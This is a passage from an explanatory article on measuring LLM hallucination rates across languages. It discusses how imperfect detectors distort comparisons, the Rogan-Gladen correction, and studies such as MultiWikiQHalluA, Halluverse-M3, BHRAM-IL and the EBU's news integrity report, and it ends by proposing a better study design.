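The detector misses more hallucinations in B but raises twice as many false alarms there, so B appears to have the higher rate. If the true rate were 60% in both languages, B would instead appear to have the lower rate, because the same detector would report 52% in A and 44% in B.

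Researchers can correct for this if they know the sensitivity and specificity in each language:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A, this gives (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14/0.70 = 20%. For B, it gives 0.08/0.40, also 20%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the sum in the table, hits plus false alarms.

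To use the formula, researchers need people to label some replies in each language, and the detector must make the same kinds of error on those replies as on the rest. Researchers cannot reuse labels from one language for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly distinguishes calibrating a judge once for all the models it grades from calibrating it separately for each model.

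The correction is also imprecise when the detector is weak. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.70 for A but only 0.40 for B, and a smaller divisor magnifies any error in the estimates. Suppose that people label 100 hallucinated and 100 sound replies in each language, and the detector then grades a very large number of others. The corrected rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 7 points in A and 16 points in B, by the method of Lee and colleagues. If people instead graded 200 randomly chosen replies in each language without the detector, the margin would be under 6 points in both.

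A detector therefore has to be quite accurate before it improves on a modest amount of human grading. Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than human grading alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Low-resource languages are likely to be the hard case, since detectors are probably weakest there and native annotators may be harder to find.

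### Higher rates in Danish and Icelandic

In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) use a detector of this kind to measure hallucination in generated answers. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, gives a model a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appears word for word in the article. A hallucination here is therefore a faithfulness error, and the model does not need to have learned the fact beforehand.

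GPT-5-mini generated training data for the detectors by rewriting correct answers to include false facts, dates or numbers. It produced 5,000 such answers in each of 215 languages, and detectors were trained for 30 European ones. Each detector marks individual tokens as supported or unsupported. The published results cover 1,000 test questions in each of four languages.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
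|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

*Share of answers with at least one token flagged as hallucinated.*

The pattern is consistent, but Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may inflate the rates, particularly in lower-resource languages. They also note that models split words in these languages into more tokens, which gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. This matters most for the share of answers flagged, because a single flagged token is enough to flag an answer. If each token in a hallucination-free answer had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag about 10% of such answers with 10 tokens and 18% of those with 20.

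The detector flagged more answers in Danish than in German for every model. Its known accuracy does not explain this difference, because it labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in both languages when tested on induced errors. However, a detector can do well on induced errors and badly on natural ones, as HalluJudge did, so this one may still be less accurate in one language than the other on the models' own answers.

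The table limits how much of the difference false alarms can explain. The detector flagged 18% of Cogito-Qwen's Icelandic answers, so if that model had made no errors in Icelandic, the false-alarm rate would be 18%. It can't be much higher, as long as the detector flags hallucinated answers more often than sound ones and treats all the models alike. The smallest Qwen model had 60% of its Icelandic answers flagged. Even at an 18% false-alarm rate, and with every real error caught, it would have hallucinated in (60 − 18) / (100 − 18), or 51%, of them. Only 7% of its English answers were flagged, so its hallucination rates in the two languages could be equal only if the detector missed most of the English errors.

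The difference for that model is therefore probably real, although the detector might also flag clumsy Icelandic that contains no false statement. The difference is less certain for the larger models. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity in Icelandic were both 85%, Cogito-Qwen's rate of 18% would fall to about 4% after correction, not far from the rates in English. Native speakers could settle this by grading a few hundred of the answers.

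Because the article contains the answer, a real gap on this test would come from difficulty reading the question and article or writing the answer. It would not show that the models know fewer facts in Icelandic.

### Thirty languages with no clear pattern

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) studied more languages in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* and reached a different result. They chose 25,685 articles from the Wikipedias of 30 languages and had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions that could be answered from the articles. Eleven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered the questions without access to the articles. A detector with access to the relevant article then marked hallucinated tokens in the answers.

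The estimated hallucination rate averaged between 7% and 12% of tokens, depending on the model. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%. The rates did not correlate with the size of a language's Wikipedia or with its share of Common Crawl. Models wrote longer answers in high-resource languages, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens even though the rate was no higher.

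In an earlier study of a related task, *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had models write biographies in 19 languages and compared them with Wikipedia pages. Hallucination rates varied, especially between high- and low-resource languages. The Wikipedia pages themselves could contribute to such a gap. If a person's page is long in English and short in another language, the English page may support a true statement about their childhood while the other does not.

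Obaid ul Islam and colleagues were aware that their detector made errors, and corrected for them with a different formula:

estimated rate = precision × share of tokens flagged / recall

This works if hallucinations are equally common in the labelled data and in the answers being graded. Otherwise the precision is wrong, because it depends on how common hallucinations are. In the invented example above, suppose researchers measured the detector on test sets in which half the replies were hallucinated. Its precision would be 89% in A and 75% in B. The formula would estimate 0.89 × 24% / 0.80, or about 27%, for A and 35% for B. The true rate is 20% in both, so the correction would double the false gap from four points to eight. Lee and colleagues show that several other corrections fail for the same reason, while the Rogan-Gladen formula does not depend on how common hallucinations are in the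 labelled data.

The labelled data probably had a different mix, because GPT-4 wrote the answers and then inserted errors as instructed. People labelled these answers in only five languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. For the other 25, the labels came from GPT-4's record of what it had changed. All five are high-resource languages, so nobody checked the detector against human labels in the languages where it was most likely to fail.

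The researchers defend this by comparing estimates based on GPT-4's labels with estimates based on human labels, and report a correlation of 0.83 across the five languages and three models. But both estimates start from the same number of flagged tokens, so some correlation is inevitable. For answers labelled by several people, the researchers also kept the labels of whichever annotator agreed most with GPT-4. The detector's F1 was much lower against human labels than against GPT-4's, falling from 89.5% to 65.0% in German and from 82.5% to 61.6% in Arabic.

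The two Gemma 2 models had the lowest average rates over the 30 languages, although Google lists English as their only supported language. This is hard to explain if the rates mainly reflect knowledge of each language. Gemma may have learned more from other languages than Google's listing suggests, or it may have given vaguer answers with less to flag. The study measured whether answers were correct but not how much of the relevant information they covered, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

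The questions also came from different articles in each language, so a model might do well in Sindhi because the Sindhi questions were easier. This study is therefore weak evidence that the gap is absent, but it does show that not every method produces a higher rate in low-resource languages.

### Whether judges do worse in some languages

Detection benchmarks test the graders themselves. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built *Halluverse-M3* from English answers to questions and English summaries of dialogues. They translated these into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish with Google Translate, and native speakers removed bad translations. GPT-4o then inserted one error into each text. The tested models saw the original and altered versions side by side and had to classify the error as a wrong name, a wrong relation between things, or a whole unsupported statement.

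| | English | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question answering | 88.6% | 85.1% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o, dialogue summaries | 80.2% | 76.0% | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| Agreement between annotators (kappa) | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

On both tasks, all 14 models did best in English, followed by Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. This supports the view that measuring tools work worse in some languages. A developer who used GPT-4o as a judge in English and Hindi could not assume its error rates were the same in both. The task is easier than ordinary detection, though, because the model is given the correct text and told that the other version contains an error.

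But human agreement fell in the same order. The Hindi items may have been less clear, which would partly explain the judges' lower scores. GPT-4o's insertions also introduced grammatical errors, especially in Turkish and Hindi, and the researchers had to discard many of those items. In question answering, GPT-4o scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower in Hindi than in English on each type of error, so a different mix of errors does not explain the gap.

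Annotators may also apply different standards in different languages. In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition, systems had to find the hallucinated parts of models' answers in 14 languages. The organisers found that the amount of hallucination varied between languages, and that annotators often disagreed about which words to mark. If one language's annotators mark only a wrong date and another's mark the whole clause around it, the second language will have more words marked as hallucinated for the same error.

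The largest recent comparison with human graders is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU worked with the BBC and others to test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", an example that DW gives. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. Almost half the answers had at least one significant issue, a third had serious sourcing problems and a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details.

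The EBU concludes that assistants misrepresent the news "no matter which language" people use. Journalists judged the answers, so a detector's weakness in a particular language can't explain this finding. The problem could still be twice as common in one language as in another. The headline figures combine invented facts with missing sources, so they are not hallucination rates. To compare languages, the organisers would need some journalists to grade answers in two languages, which would show whether one newsroom was stricter than another.

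### Translated and locally written questions

*BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) evaluates generated answers in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. The researchers tested 14 open models on 10,265 of its 36,047 questions. The questions cover facts, mathematics, reasoning and the order of historical events. Some have false premises, such as one asking who the prime minister of Gujarat is, when that Indian state has a chief minister. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated nearly all the questions from English, and bilingual annotators reviewed about 10%.

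Models did best in English, and they generally did slightly better in Hindi and Gujarati than in Marathi and Odia. The gap between English and the Indian languages was large for questions with false premises, where the average score was 0.57 in English and about 0.38 in the others. The models could really be weaker in those languages, or the translations could have repaired or blurred the mistake in the question, which would make the expected answer wrong.

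Scores depended heavily on how strictly answers were marked for spelling and language. The average was 0.23 when most answers had to match the expected text exactly and be in the right language. It rose to 0.385 when Terdalkar and colleagues accepted small differences in spelling and compared an answer in the wrong language with the expected answer in that language. On general questions about world geography, the same change raised the average from 0.07 to 0.38.

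They call an answer in the wrong language a "language hallucination" and count it separately. These made up between 16% and 47% of a model's answers, depending on the model and the language of the instructions. Such an answer breaks the user's instruction, so it may count as a faithfulness error, but it can still be factually correct. A user who reads only Odia cannot use an answer in English, though one who reads both languages may not mind.

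When the instructions were in the same language as the question instead of English, most models answered in the wrong language less often, but 13 of the 14 scored lower on the exact measure. Qwen3 8B's score, for example, fell from 0.42 to 0.35. If a study changes the language of both the question and the instructions, its results cannot show which change caused a drop in scores.

The results are also some evidence of a real difference in knowledge. Krutrim-2, a model trained mainly on Indian languages, did worse than the larger GPT-OSS and Gemma models on general facts but slightly better on facts about India. This fits the argument that models make more errors on facts that are rare in their training data. But even the questions about India were translations from English, so they may not resemble what people in India would ask in their own languages.

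Translated questions test the same facts in every language, but someone chose those facts in English, probably from subjects that English text covers well. Questions that local people write are more realistic, but they test different facts, which may be harder. This invented example shows how much the choice can matter.

| Hallucination rate | Asked in English | Asked in Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
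| Facts about the United States | 10% | 18% |
| Facts about Iceland | 30% | 38% |

Researchers would find a gap of 8 points if they translated American questions into Icelandic, but a gap of 28, from 10% to 38%, if each country wrote its own questions. Only the full table shows that asking in Icelandic adds 8 points and asking about Iceland adds 20, in either language. Both effects are real, and an Icelander asking about local history would face both. Asking in English would remove only 8 of the 28 points.

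### A test that could separate the explanations

A better study would start with matched facts checked by local experts, half from each language's region. Native speakers would write each question directly from the fact, rather than translating it, and list the acceptable spellings of the answer. Each model would answer every question several times in both languages. In half the trials, it would also receive a short passage containing the answer, written in the language of the question.

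Native speakers would grade a random sample of the models' natural answers without seeing the detector's verdict. With about 400 answers per language, an estimated rate of 20% would have a margin of error of roughly 4 points. Bilingual annotators would grade some answers in both languages to check that the two groups used the same standard. The researchers could also use these grades to measure the detector's sensitivity and specificity separately for each language, and preferably for each model. They would use the detector on the remaining answers only if it made the corrected estimates more precise.

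If the detector reports a gap of 10 points between English and Icelandic but the annotators find the same rate in both, the detector is causing the gap. If the annotators also find a gap of 10 points, the models do worse in Icelandic, and the trials with a passage would help to show why. If the gap disappears when the models have the passage, they probably lacked the fact or could not recall it in Icelandic. If the gap remains, they have trouble reading or writing the language.

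The same design would need an extra step for conversations, because almost none of the current evidence comes from real multi-turn exchanges. Das, Hasan and colleagues used conversations between people, translated from English, and Abdaljalil and colleagues used summaries of dialogues. The other multilingual studies graded answers to separate questions. AuthenHallu's real conversations are all in English, and Hy-MultiTurn's long ones are all in Chinese. If models build on their own errors, a small difference between languages in the first reply could grow over later turns, and none of these studies could detect that growth.
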